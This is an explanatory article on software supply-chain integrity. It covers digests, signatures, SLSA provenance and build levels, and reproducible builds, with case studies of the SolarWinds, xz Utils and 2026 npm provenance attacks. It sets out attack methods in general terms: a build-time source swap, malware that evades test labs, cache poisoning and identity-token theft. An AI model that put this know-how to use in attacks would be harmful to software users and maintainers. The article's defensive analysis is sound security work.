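Most of this protection came from digests. Only Go checked signatures by default. Six others, including npm and Maven, could check them after extra configuration, and nine had missing or incomplete verification code. The remaining nine had no signatures to check. One of these, vcpkg, shows that a package manager can detect altered packages without signatures if it gets the right digests from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

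The results apply to particular versions and default commands. Ryan simulated the attack, so the results don't show how often attackers take over real repositories. Ryan expects more such attacks if developers' own accounts become harder to steal.

The ordering service is written in Python, and its pipeline might well install packages with Pip's default settings. If a compromised repository supplied an altered package, Pip would install it and the build would copy it into the image. The company would then sign the image, and the production servers would accept it.

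## What does build provenance add to a signature?

The signature on the ordering service's image doesn't show where the signed bytes came from. Build provenance adds the build platform's own record of the source, the settings and the resulting file. The production servers can compare that record with what the company expects before they start the image.

### What the record contains

SLSA recommends writing provenance as an in-toto statement, a format from an open framework for securing the steps of software production. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines its main parts:

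- **Subject:** the artifacts that the statement is about, each identified by its digest.
- **Predicate type:** a label for the kind of claim that follows, such as build provenance or the result of a vulnerability scan.
- **Predicate:** the claim itself.

A signature covers the whole statement. Software matches a statement to a file only by digest, so an image keeps its provenance even if someone renames it.

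The predicate for build provenance has two halves. The build definition lists what went into the build, and the run details identify the platform and the particular run. For the ordering service, with made-up values and simplified field names, the record might look like this:

```text
subject:              ordering-service image, sha256 b83e50f7…
predicate type:       SLSA build provenance, version 1

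build definition
  build type:         container image built by a workflow
  external parameters
    repository:       ordering-company/ordering-service
    branch:           main
    workflow:         release.yml
  internal parameters
    machine image:    linux-2026-11
  dependencies
    source:           git commit 4be1c07a…
    base image:       sha256 19d4ac02…

run details
  builder:            the hosted build platform
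  started:            2026-12-01 10:50
  finished:           2026-12-01 10:54
```

External parameters come from whoever starts the build, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires verifiers to check them. Internal parameters come from the platform, which the verifier has to trust anyway, and they mainly help with debugging.

The code on the `main` branch changes over time, so the record also lists the exact commit under "dependencies". A verifier who also has the Source Track attestation for that commit can trace the image back to the controls on the main branch. The rest of the dependency list may omit packages that are in the image, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level.

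### Checking the record against a policy

The company writes a policy with the values it expects, and the production servers compare each field with it:

| Field | Policy | Result | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A key the company accepts for this builder | Valid | Someone forged or edited the record |
| Subject | The digest of the downloaded image | Match | Someone swapped or altered the image |
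| Predicate type | Build provenance, version 1 | Match | The statement is about something else, such as a scan |
| Builder | The hosted build platform | Match | The build ran on a platform the company hasn't vetted |
| Build type | Container image built by a workflow | Match | The parameters have a different meaning |
| Repository | `ordering-company/ordering-service` | Match | The code came from an unofficial copy |
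| Branch | `main` | Match | The code came from an unprotected branch |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | Match | The build followed different steps, such as a debugging workflow |
| Other external parameters | None | None | Someone passed in a setting that changes the program |

The image passes despite the missing order limit, because `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE` isn't an input to the build and the record has no field for it.

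The policy protects against an attacker who can start builds on the same platform and publish to the company's registry, but can't change the company's repository. Suppose the attacker copies the repository, adds malicious code and builds the copy. The platform issues genuine, correctly signed provenance for the resulting image. The production servers reject the image because its provenance lists the attacker's copy as the source. If they had checked only that the image had validly signed provenance, they would have started it.

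The ordering company can easily write a policy for its own service, but it also uses packages from strangers. SLSA describes three ways to set the expected values for those packages. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert if later provenance differs, which gives no protection if the first version was malicious. The package's producer can declare the values, but an attacker who takes over the producer's account must not be able to change them alone. Or the values can follow from the package's name, as in the Go programming language, where the name is the address of the source repository.

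### Build Levels 0 to 3

A record is only as reliable as the platform that wrote it. SLSA's *Build* grades this reliability in four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Everyone who handled the file |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository | The producer, and everyone who handled the file or the record |
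| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from its signing secrets | Tampering during the build | The platform and the people who run it |

Anyone can forge Level 1 provenance. At Level 2, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. At Level 3, the attacker has to exploit a weakness in the platform, which most adversaries are not able to do.

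According to SLSA, the provenance that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, supports by default reaches Level 2. This is enough to expose an impostor who publishes a package under a familiar name but can't build it from the genuine repository, though not an attacker whose code runs inside the genuine build. On GitHub, developers can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Customers then need to trust whoever controls the shared workflow rather than each developer.

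Even Level 3 does not protect against a malicious administrator of the build platform. Each verifier therefore keeps its own list of accepted builders and the highest level it credits to each one. A cautious customer may treat a platform that advertises Level 3 as Level 2.

A level also describes only one build, so the ordering service's image could reach Level 3 while containing packages at Level 0. SLSA is designed this way so that a company can reach a level without waiting for all its dependencies to reach it.

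### What Level 3 isolation requires

A build runs commands that the project's developers chose, together with code from the packages it downloads. Any of this could be malicious. Level 3 limits the damage by separating the build from the platform's control plane, the part that starts builds and writes provenance. SLSA sets out five guarantees, which must hold even between two builds of the same project:

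- **Signing secrets.** No build can reach the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance. If the key were on the machine that runs the build, a malicious script could write a false record and sign it.
- **Simultaneous builds.** Two builds that run at the same time can't affect each other. On a shared machine, one build could wait for another to start and swap its source files, and the second build's provenance would still name the original source.
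- **Later builds.** Every build starts in a fresh environment and leaves nothing behind. Otherwise an attacker could replace a build tool during one run and let the altered tool insert code during the next.
- **Caches.** No build can put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output has to be the same with or without the cache.
- **Remote influence.** Nobody can steer a running build from outside unless the provenance records it as an external parameter. This covers an engineer who logs in to the build machine to debug a problem.

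A build cache stores earlier results so that later builds can reuse them. Suppose an attacker compiles the file that checks whether a user may log in, using a setting that replaces the check with "true". If the cache stores the result under the digest of the source file alone, the next normal build uses the attacker's version. The source hasn't changed, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. To prevent this, the platform can index each entry by everything that went into it, including the settings and the compiler, and let only the control plane write to the cache. Attackers used a poisoned cache against the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026, and the malicious packages carried valid provenance.

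Isolation doesn't prevent careless builds. A Level 3 build may download a script from the internet and run it, or run part of the work on a machine outside the platform's control. SLSA describes the aim of isolation as ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

### Verification summaries

The ordering service may depend on hundreds of packages, each with its own provenance, source attestations and scan results. Few companies can check all of these for every release. A company can delegate the work to a verifier it trusts. The verifier examines an artifact and its attestations, applies a policy and signs a short statement of the outcome, called a verification summary attestation. The Source Track uses the same format to record the outcome for a revision.

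SLSA's *verification summary* records the verdict, the policy the verifier applied and the address the artifact is meant to come from. It can also list how many dependencies reached each level. In the specification's example, an artifact at Level 3 has five dependencies at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1.

A production server then has much less to check:

1. The signature is valid and belongs to the named verifier.
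2. The digest in the summary matches the image.
3. The address is the one the server requested.
4. The result is "PASSED", at the level the company requires.

The address prevents an attacker from passing off another package as the ordering service's image. The attacker could publish a package under another name, obtain a genuine summary for it, and substitute both for the image. The signature and digest would be correct, but the address would belong to the other package.

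Summaries also let a supplier show that its build passed a check without revealing its pipeline, which may be confidential. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes Macaron, a tool that issues summaries recording the policy it applied and whether the software passed. The customer then has to trust the verifier, because an intruder who controls it can sign a "PASSED" result for anything.

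### Rebuilding from the same source

Provenance asks the customer to believe one build platform. A reproducible build offers evidence from a second one. The build is a function that turns source code *s*, an environment *e* and build instructions *i* into an artifact. The company and an independent rebuilder each run it and compare digests:

*m₁* = Build₁(*s*, *e*, *i*), *m₂* = Build₂(*s*, *e*, *i*)

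*H(m₁)* = *H(m₂)*?

If the digests match, an attacker who tampered with the build must have made the same change on both platforms. The rebuilders therefore have to be independent. SLSA warns that if they all run the same pipeline software, a single flaw in it could let an attacker compromise them all.

A match between the two builds ties the artifact to the source, but it isn't evidence that the source is sound. The builds would still match if the official repository contained a malicious commit, or if both builds downloaded the same malicious package.

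A mismatch is harder to interpret, because ordinary builds of the same code often differ for harmless reasons. A build may insert the current time, the name of a temporary folder or a list of files in no fixed order. On PyPI, timestamps inside package archives were the main reason files failed to match byte for byte, according to earlier research described in *No Snake Oil* (2026).

Members of the Debian community started the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to remove such differences, according to *Lila* (2026). *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports that F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, has run a server since 2018 that rebuilds apps after publication and posts the results. Closed-source companies have a harder time because they must either show their code to outsiders or pay for several independent build systems of their own.

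Debian records how it built each package. Registries such as npm and PyPI receive finished files without a complete record of how they were built, so an outsider who wants to rebuild a file must first work out which source revision, tools and commands produced it. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this is possible by writing a program that tried to rebuild the latest version of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical to the published file byte for byte, or differed only in archive details such as timestamps or in certain files and fields that don't affect how the code runs.

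For packages without provenance, the results were as follows. The last column multiplies the first two:

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matched, out of all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | About 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | About 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |

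These figures overstate the registries' performance because the experiment left out packages with no valid link to a public repository, which made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry. For the rest, the most common obstacle was finding the right commit. The Rust registry did best partly because its packages record the commit they came from.

Packages with provenance did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, and 73.2% of those matched. Provenance identifies the commit, but Solarin and colleagues found that this accounts for little of the difference. When they rebuilt the same packages without using the provenance, the share that matched fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly. Projects that publish provenance seem to have more orderly builds in the first place.

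The team then examined 134 packages with provenance whose rebuilds weren't identical, and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one Python package's original build used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, while the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different code. In another 38 cases, the release workflow had edited the source before building, and in 28 it had generated extra files.

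In 11 cases, the rebuild used a different commit from the one behind the published package. This can happen even if the platform records everything accurately. Some release workflows start from one commit, change the version number, save the change as a new commit and publish that. The provenance may list the original commit, so a reviewer who follows it reads slightly different code from what customers receive.

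Rerunning a project's original release workflow improved the result for only 5 of 210 packages, and only one of those went from a mismatch to an exact match. Better records of tool versions would help more. Packages that compile code for a particular type of processor remain hard to reproduce, because the result depends on the exact compiler and its settings.

Google runs a similar service, OSS Rebuild, for popular packages. In a comparison on 600 packages, OSS Rebuild verified 158 and the researchers' program verified 331. In 39% of cases, neither could verify the package, even though all 600 came from widely used software.

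### Who publishes provenance, and who checks it

Estimates of provenance adoption depend heavily on which packages researchers count. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest version of packages across whole registries and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Of these, 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had provenance. Registries hold many packages that nobody has updated for years, so the higher figures better reflect adoption in actively maintained software.

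Large customers can increase adoption further through their contracts. SLSA suggests that buyers require suppliers to implement the standard or be certified by an outside auditor. This is most useful for closed-source software, where the customer has no public repository to compare with the provenance record. Buyers may also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components so that customers can look up known vulnerabilities and license terms. The list doesn't show how the product was built, but provenance can make it more credible.

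Provenance helps only if someone checks it. A registry can check it when a package arrives, which protects every user unless an attacker takes over the registry. Users can check it when they download a package, or an independent monitor can check packages continuously and publish the results. People can also inspect provenance by hand. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a page that links to a package's source commit, build file and entry in a public log. npm checks that the linked commit and repository still exist, but the reader has to judge whether they are the right ones.

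It is hard to establish how often customers verify provenance because checks on private machines leave no public trace. The closest evidence concerns pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered an optional rule that rejects a package version if its publishing evidence is weaker than an earlier version's, for instance if it lacks provenance that earlier versions had. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on. This count isn't a verification rate, because it excludes private projects and the rule checks only whether evidence is present, not whether it matches the expected source.

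The rule also blocks legitimate software. With it on, pnpm 10 couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance. More than a third of the repositories that use the rule have made exceptions to it.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 12 reconstructed attacks in which someone had used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare them with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule, 13 of them by attaching provenance from their own repository. A policy that named the expected repository, like the ordering company's, would have rejected that provenance.

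Waiting a day before installing any new release is simpler than checking provenance and would have worked better against these attacks. Most of the malicious releases were online for only a few hours before being removed, so the delay alone would have protected a customer from 36 of the 41.

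## How did SolarWinds ship malicious code under a valid signature?

SolarWinds, an American software company, sells Orion, a suite of programs for monitoring and managing computer networks. In 2020, intruders modified several Orion updates to include a backdoor, a hidden way to control a computer from outside. SolarWinds signed the updates and sent them to its customers, whose computers accepted them. Investigators call the backdoor SUNBURST and the tool that inserted it SUNSPOT.

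### From the first intrusion to the discovery

SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how the intruders got in. Its three main theories are an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a trick such as a phishing email. In January 2021, the company dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021, it had evidence that the intruders had been exploring its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, so they were probably inside by January 2019.

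The intruders ran their first known test on 12 September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October, they altered an Orion release to see whether they could insert code into a build. The release contained test code but no backdoor. SolarWinds sent it to customers, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and nobody noticed the change.

On 20 February 2020, the intruders probably compiled the copy of SUNSPOT that investigators later found. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, gives that date in its technical analysis, *SUNSPOT*. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released versions of Orion that contained the SUNBURST backdoor. In June, the intruders removed the backdoor code from the company's systems.

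SolarWinds had two chances to find the backdoor earlier, when customers reported suspicious activity that may have come from it. The company investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security firms, but they didn't find the cause. The second report came in November 2020.

That same month, the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems and later told SolarWinds that someone had compromised Orion, according to the US government's audit office, GAO. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye made it public the next day. This was nine months after the first release with the backdoor and 14 months after the altered test release.

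### How many customers the attackers reached

About 18,000 customers received an affected version. In a joint statement published by the cybersecurity agency CISA (2021), US security agencies said the attackers had gone on to compromise "a much smaller number" of them. By then, the agencies had identified fewer than ten US government bodies in the smaller group. They said the attackers were probably Russian and that the purpose was to gather intelligence.

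In May 2021, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had used SUNBURST to hack fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers who downloaded it. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. The estimate comes from a sample of internet address lookups, so it isn't a complete count. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but US officials also described the group of hacked customers as small.

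The number of victims of the wider campaign is harder to establish because the attackers didn't rely on Orion alone. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes investigations at organizations where the attackers appeared to have abused login credentials but nobody had found an affected copy of Orion.

### How SUNSPOT altered a build

SUNSPOT ran in the background on a build server, the machine that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. In general terms, it worked like this:

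1. It waited until the server began to build Orion.
2. It checked that one particular source file was the version the attackers had prepared for.
3. It saved a copy of that file and put an altered version in its place, just before the compiler read it. The compiler is the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.
4. When the build ended, it restored the original file.

The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if it was the expected version. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings about the code they added. CrowdStrike found that they had probably built in a way to shut SUNSPOT down safely, since stopping it halfway through a swap could have broken the build.

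A developer who compared the source file on the server with the one in the repository would have needed to do so at the right moment:

| Moment | Source file on the build server | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before the build | Original | The files match |
| While the compiler reads the file | Altered | The files differ |
| After the build | Original, restored | The files match |

According to SolarWinds, the intruders did not modify the source repository. The malicious change therefore never appeared in a diff for reviewers to reject, and additional reviewers would have read the same clean code.

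The signing step came too late to help. Let *s* be the source in the repository and *s\** the same source with one file replaced. As before, *e* is the build environment and *i* the instructions. The server produced

*m\** = Build(*s\**, *e*, *i*)

and SolarWinds then signed the result:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m\*)*)

A customer's computer received *m\**, calculated the same digest and found the signature valid, because the file had not changed since SolarWinds signed it. The signing system had no clean copy of the program to compare with *m\**. It couldn't have used the digest of the source code either, because a compiled program is a different file from its source code and has a different digest.

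Two common pieces of security advice therefore failed, as David Wheeler points out in the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021). Installing only signed software didn't protect customers, because SolarWinds had signed the backdoored update. Updating to the latest version didn't help either, because the update contained the backdoor.

Tests of the finished program might also have missed the backdoor. SUNBURST did nothing until its file was at least twelve days old, and it stayed inactive on networks whose names suggested a test lab or SolarWinds itself. It also looked for security software and, depending on what it found, either shut down or tried to disable the product. *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021) concludes that many of these checks were probably there to keep SolarWinds' developers from detecting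 the backdoor. If SolarWinds had run the signed file on its own network for a month, it would probably have seen only Orion's normal behavior.

### Which controls would have stopped it?

Some answers come from what investigators found. Others are inferences, because SolarWinds didn't have the control in place or hasn't said that it did.

| Control | Would it have stopped the attack? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
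| Two-person review | No. The altered code was never in the repository | Follows from SolarWinds' findings |
| Code signature | No. SolarWinds signed the altered program | Established |
| Provenance at Build Level 2 | Probably not. The record would have named the correct source | Inference |
| Provenance at Build Level 3 | Possibly. It depends on how much of the build platform the attackers controlled | Inference |
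| Reproducible builds | Probably, if someone had rebuilt Orion on a clean machine before release and compared the results | Inference |
| Network monitoring | No. Government and commercial tools missed the backdoor | Established |
| Blocking outgoing connections | It didn't keep the backdoor out, but it prevented further exploitation | Established for some customers |

**Build Level 2.** Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, but SUNSPOT acted during it. If SolarWinds had issued provenance for an altered release, it might have contained:

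```text
subject:      the Orion program with the backdoor
repository:   SolarWinds' official repository
commit:       the revision that reviewers approved
builder:      SolarWinds' build platform
```

The record would have correctly listed the shipped file's digest and the approved commit that the platform fetched. A customer who checked every field against a strict policy would have accepted the program. The record would have been wrong only in implying that the compiler read the fetched files unchanged.

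Build Level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build, so an implant left on one machine would have disappeared with that machine. SUNSPOT needed a machine that survived from one build to the next, and the attackers had set the malware to start again whenever the server restarted.

This protection is designed for cases where the attacker controls a build but not the platform. The SolarWinds intruders had stolen credentials and had months to study the company's systems. If they had gained administrator rights over the platform, they could have put SUNSPOT in the template it used to create new machines, and every "clean" machine would have started with the implant. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* claims only that, in the SolarWinds case, the higher levels make it "more difficult" for an attacker to forge provenance and keep a foothold.

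SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a draft addition to the standard, is meant to reduce how much customers must trust the platform. Under the draft, the platform would have to check signed provenance for the machine template before using it. At higher levels, the underlying computer system would also measure the machine as it starts and compare the measurements with known good values. These checks could expose a template that someone altered after its producer published it. They wouldn't catch a malicious tool that was in the template from the beginning, because the draft assumes that the template's software is trustworthy.

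**Reproducible builds.** Rebuilding the source *s* on an unaffected machine would have produced a program without the backdoor, and its digest would have differed from the shipped program's digest, *H(m\*)*. Verified reproducible builds are the only strong long-term countermeasure Wheeler knows of for this kind of attack. Wheeler also considers hardening the build server worthwhile, but it wasn't clear that stricter security would have kept the attackers out. SolarWinds had followed some poor practices, such as exposing passwords publicly, but it wasn't clear that the attackers had exploited them.

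For the comparison to work, Orion's builds would have had to be reproducible. Otherwise, its developers might have dismissed the difference as one of the harmless ones that ordinary builds produce. Someone outside the affected network would also have needed Orion's private source code to rebuild it. Wheeler suggests that closed-source companies could give their code to a small number of trusted rebuilders. The 2023 paper *It's like flossing your teeth* found that much of the software industry considers reproducible builds out of reach for most projects.

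EINSTEIN, the US government system that inspects traffic entering and leaving federal networks, missed the SolarWinds attack because it mostly looks for signs of known attacks, and nobody yet knew the signs of this one. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) added that commercial tools designed to spot unusual behavior had also missed it, at both government agencies and private companies.

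CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections would have neutralized the malware. On some victims' networks, CISA had seen firewalls block the backdoor's attempts to connect, and the attackers got no further. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown servers on the internet.

The rule worked without anyone having to recognize Orion as malicious, because it limited what the program could do regardless of who had signed it. CISA warned that some agencies can't block all outgoing traffic and that doing so doesn't work against every type of intrusion. For example, blocking traffic would not stop a malicious program from deleting files on the server where it runs.

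### What SolarWinds changed

By May 2021, SolarWinds was building its software in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials, and comparing the results. To repeat the attack unnoticed, an intruder would have to break into all three and make the same change in each.

SolarWinds later described a more extensive redesign:

- The system creates machines for each task and destroys them when the task is finished.
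- The company changed how it compiles its products so that the same source gives the same result.
- The first environment signs a record of every build step and stores it in a database designed to prevent later changes. The company checks these records before a release.
- The second environment has no connection to the internet, and only a few employees can use it.
- The third scans the product for security problems.

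SolarWinds used an early draft of SLSA as a guide. The draft had a single scale of four levels, and the highest required two reviewers for every change and a reproducible build that ran without network access. SolarWinds reported that it met many of the requirements for that level, but not all, and that some of its products were further along than others.

If SolarWinds' own descriptions are accurate, the comparison between environments would probably have revealed SUNSPOT, which altered builds on servers in one environment. Customers can't repeat the comparison because SolarWinds runs all three environments and keeps its source code private.

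### xz Utils: when the attacker is a maintainer

xz Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that many versions of Linux include. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power on computers running a development version of Debian. Freund suspected Debian's own package at first, but traced the problem to the xz project itself. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that someone had put a backdoor in both the project's repository and its release files. As with SolarWinds, the discovery began with odd behavior on a running computer and not with an alarm in the release process.

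Lasse Collin, the project's founder, stated that a contributor called Jia Tan had created and signed both affected releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Tan had contributed to the project since at least late 2021, gained the trust of the people who worked on it and eventually become its co-maintainer. According to The Intercept (2024), this allowed Tan to add code without anyone else's approval. Tan hadn't stolen anyone's key or broken into a build server.

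The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows that Tan gained access to the project gradually. In September 2022, Tan wrote the release summary for an upcoming version. In October, Tan joined the project's organization on GitHub, and in November, Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached them both. By the end of December, Tan was merging changes directly into the repository. The backdoor was discovered more than a year later.

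Part of the backdoor was in the repository, but another part existed only in the release tarballs, the archives of source code that a project publishes for each version. Linux distributors often build their packages from these archives. *Attestable builds* (2025) explains that maintainers of projects like xz commonly generate some build files by hand and add them to the archive. Extra files were therefore normal, and Tan could hide a malicious file among them.

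| | SolarWinds | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Who inserted the malicious code? | Intruders | A maintainer |
| Where did they insert it? | On the build server, after any review | In the repository and the release archives |
| Did the signer have the right to publish? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the signer know about the backdoor? | No | Yes |
| Which comparison could have exposed it? | The shipped program with a clean rebuild | The release archive with the repository |

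Comparing a program with its source would have been a less reliable way to catch the xz backdoor. A distributor who rebuilt the package from Tan's archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the digests would have matched. They would have differed only if the distributor had built from the repository, which lacked the extra file.

If distributors had accepted only archives with provenance showing that a hosted platform had built them from the repository, Tan couldn't have added a file by hand. Tan could still have committed the file to the repository or changed the build instructions to generate it. The provenance would then have been accurate, and every rebuild would have matched. The main benefit of this stricter process, which SLSA also claims for open-source software, is that the malicious code would have been in public view, where someone might have read it.

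Two-person review might have helped, but only if it covered the release archives as well as pull requests. The natural second reviewer was Collin, who had already trusted Tan enough to share control of the project. He would have had to spot a fault that a skilled colleague had deliberately hidden.

SLSA's controls can't stop a producer who means harm, so its *Threats & mitigations* advises customers to look for other reasons to trust the producer, such as a large community of active users who may notice bad code, or a company's fear of lawsuits and reputational damage. SolarWinds had strong legal and reputational reasons to keep malicious code out of Orion, and better control over its builds could have helped it do so. In the xz case, the attacker was the person whose intentions the release process was supposed to carry out.

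## How did malicious packages obtain valid provenance in 2026?

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware on npm with genuine build provenance. They got their own code into projects' release processes, so the malicious packages received the same kind of signed records as any other release.

The attackers exploited trusted publishing, which lets a pipeline publish npm packages without storing a long-lived password that someone could steal. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub can issue it a short-lived identity token, and npm accepts the new version if the token names the right repository and file. The run also automatically produces provenance signed through Sigstore. Anyone who controls what happens inside the workflow can therefore publish.

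### The attack on TanStack

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

The first was a workflow that ran strangers' code with the project's own privileges. GitHub normally needs a maintainer's approval to run tests on a new contributor's pull request. One type of trigger skips that approval, which is harmless for simple jobs such as labeling pull requests. TanStack also used it for a job that built the proposed code to measure its size. The attacker opened a pull request, and the job built and ran the malicious code in it. TanStack's ordinary tests never ran on this pull request because they were still waiting for approval.

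The second weakness was the build cache, which the size-measuring job shared with the release workflow. The job's read-only permissions didn't stop it from saving files there. The malicious code saved altered files to the cache at 11:29 UTC, and they stayed there after the attacker emptied and closed the pull request two minutes later.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the contaminated cache and ran the attacker's files. Those files exploited the third weakness by taking the run's identity token from the machine's memory and using it to publish directly to npm. A second merge started another release run, which published a second malicious version of each package.

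As at SolarWinds, reviewers could have read every merged line without finding the malware. The malicious commit existed only in the attacker's copy of the repository. The attacker never changed the main branch, and GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the release workflow was also unmodified. The attacker gave the commit a made-up author identity, "claude", after Anthropic's AI model.

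The packages stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA. It also affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

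An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last one appeared. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases. It also couldn't remove most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let a maintainer remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's security team, which left the malware available for longer.

### What the provenance said

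Each statement in the packages' provenance was accurate:

| Statement in the provenance | What had happened |
|---|---|
| **Subject:** the digest of the package | The published package had this digest |
| **Builder:** a machine hosted by GitHub | The release run took place on such a machine |
| **Repository:** `TanStack/router` | The run belonged to this repository |
| **Workflow:** `release.yml` | GitHub was running this workflow |
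| **Branch:** `main` | A merge into this branch had started the run |

A policy like the ordering company's would have accepted all 84 versions. The attacker's code published them by itself. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the project's tests, but a reader could easily conclude from the record that this step had released the packages.

Both release runs therefore failed, even though each had published dozens of new packages to npm. This was a clear sign of a problem, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed run, which it estimates would have exposed the attack within minutes.

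The alert could only have come after publication, because the two runs were officially marked as failed eight and six seconds after npm received their packages. A registry checking the status on arrival would have found the run still in progress. A more careful attacker could also have left the tests intact. TanStack counts the broken tests as luck and believes such an attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

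### Did the packages reach Build Level 3?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports made the same claim. If this were true, SLSA's highest build level would have failed against an attack it was designed to prevent.

SLSA's authors replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The attack broke three of the rules for Level 3:

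- One run put false entries into a cache that another run used.
- Code from the first run affected the environment of the second.
- Code inside the build reached the identity used to sign the provenance.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but the standard's text supports its position on the Level 3 label. A platform that lets one run contaminate another's cache doesn't meet Level 3, however convincing its records look. The project's claim that Level 3 would have blocked this route is therefore true almost by definition, because a platform that failed to block it wouldn't meet Level 3.

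The mistake was easy to make because provenance identifies the builder but doesn't include its level. A customer who wrongly listed GitHub's ordinary build machines as Level 3 would have accepted the TanStack packages even if their policy required Level 3.

Even real Level 3 isolation would have solved only part of the problem. The SLSA standard doesn't cover the workflow that ran strangers' code, and according to SLSA, attackers can also use the same misconfiguration for other attacks, such as stealing publishing credentials.

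They also concede that no level shows whether the code that ran was what the producer intended. Level 3 guarantees that the platform faithfully turned its inputs into a package. They write that if an attacker controls code inside a trusted workflow, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended." A stricter policy can't detect this, because the evidence is accurate.

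### Four later attacks

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the malicious npm packages in the May wave were the first with valid SLSA provenance. More followed within weeks. The later attackers used different entry points, so a control that blocks one may not block another.

| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | What the provenance named |
|---|---|---|
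| TanStack, May | The build cache, by way of an outsider's pull request | The right repository, workflow and branch |
| Red Hat, June | Temporary branches, through a maintainer's account | The right repository and workflow file name, but a temporary branch |
| AsyncAPI, July | Release branches, through a stolen bot token | The right workflow, but an unauthorized commit |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | An outsider's pull request, which the release workflow itself ran | The project's own release workflow |
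| GHAPPIER, September | The main branch, through a maintainer's account | The attacker's commit |

On 1 June, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 versions, all with authentic provenance. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorized commits. The packages were parts of a web console, and Red Hat said it had released no new version of the console while the malicious packages were available.

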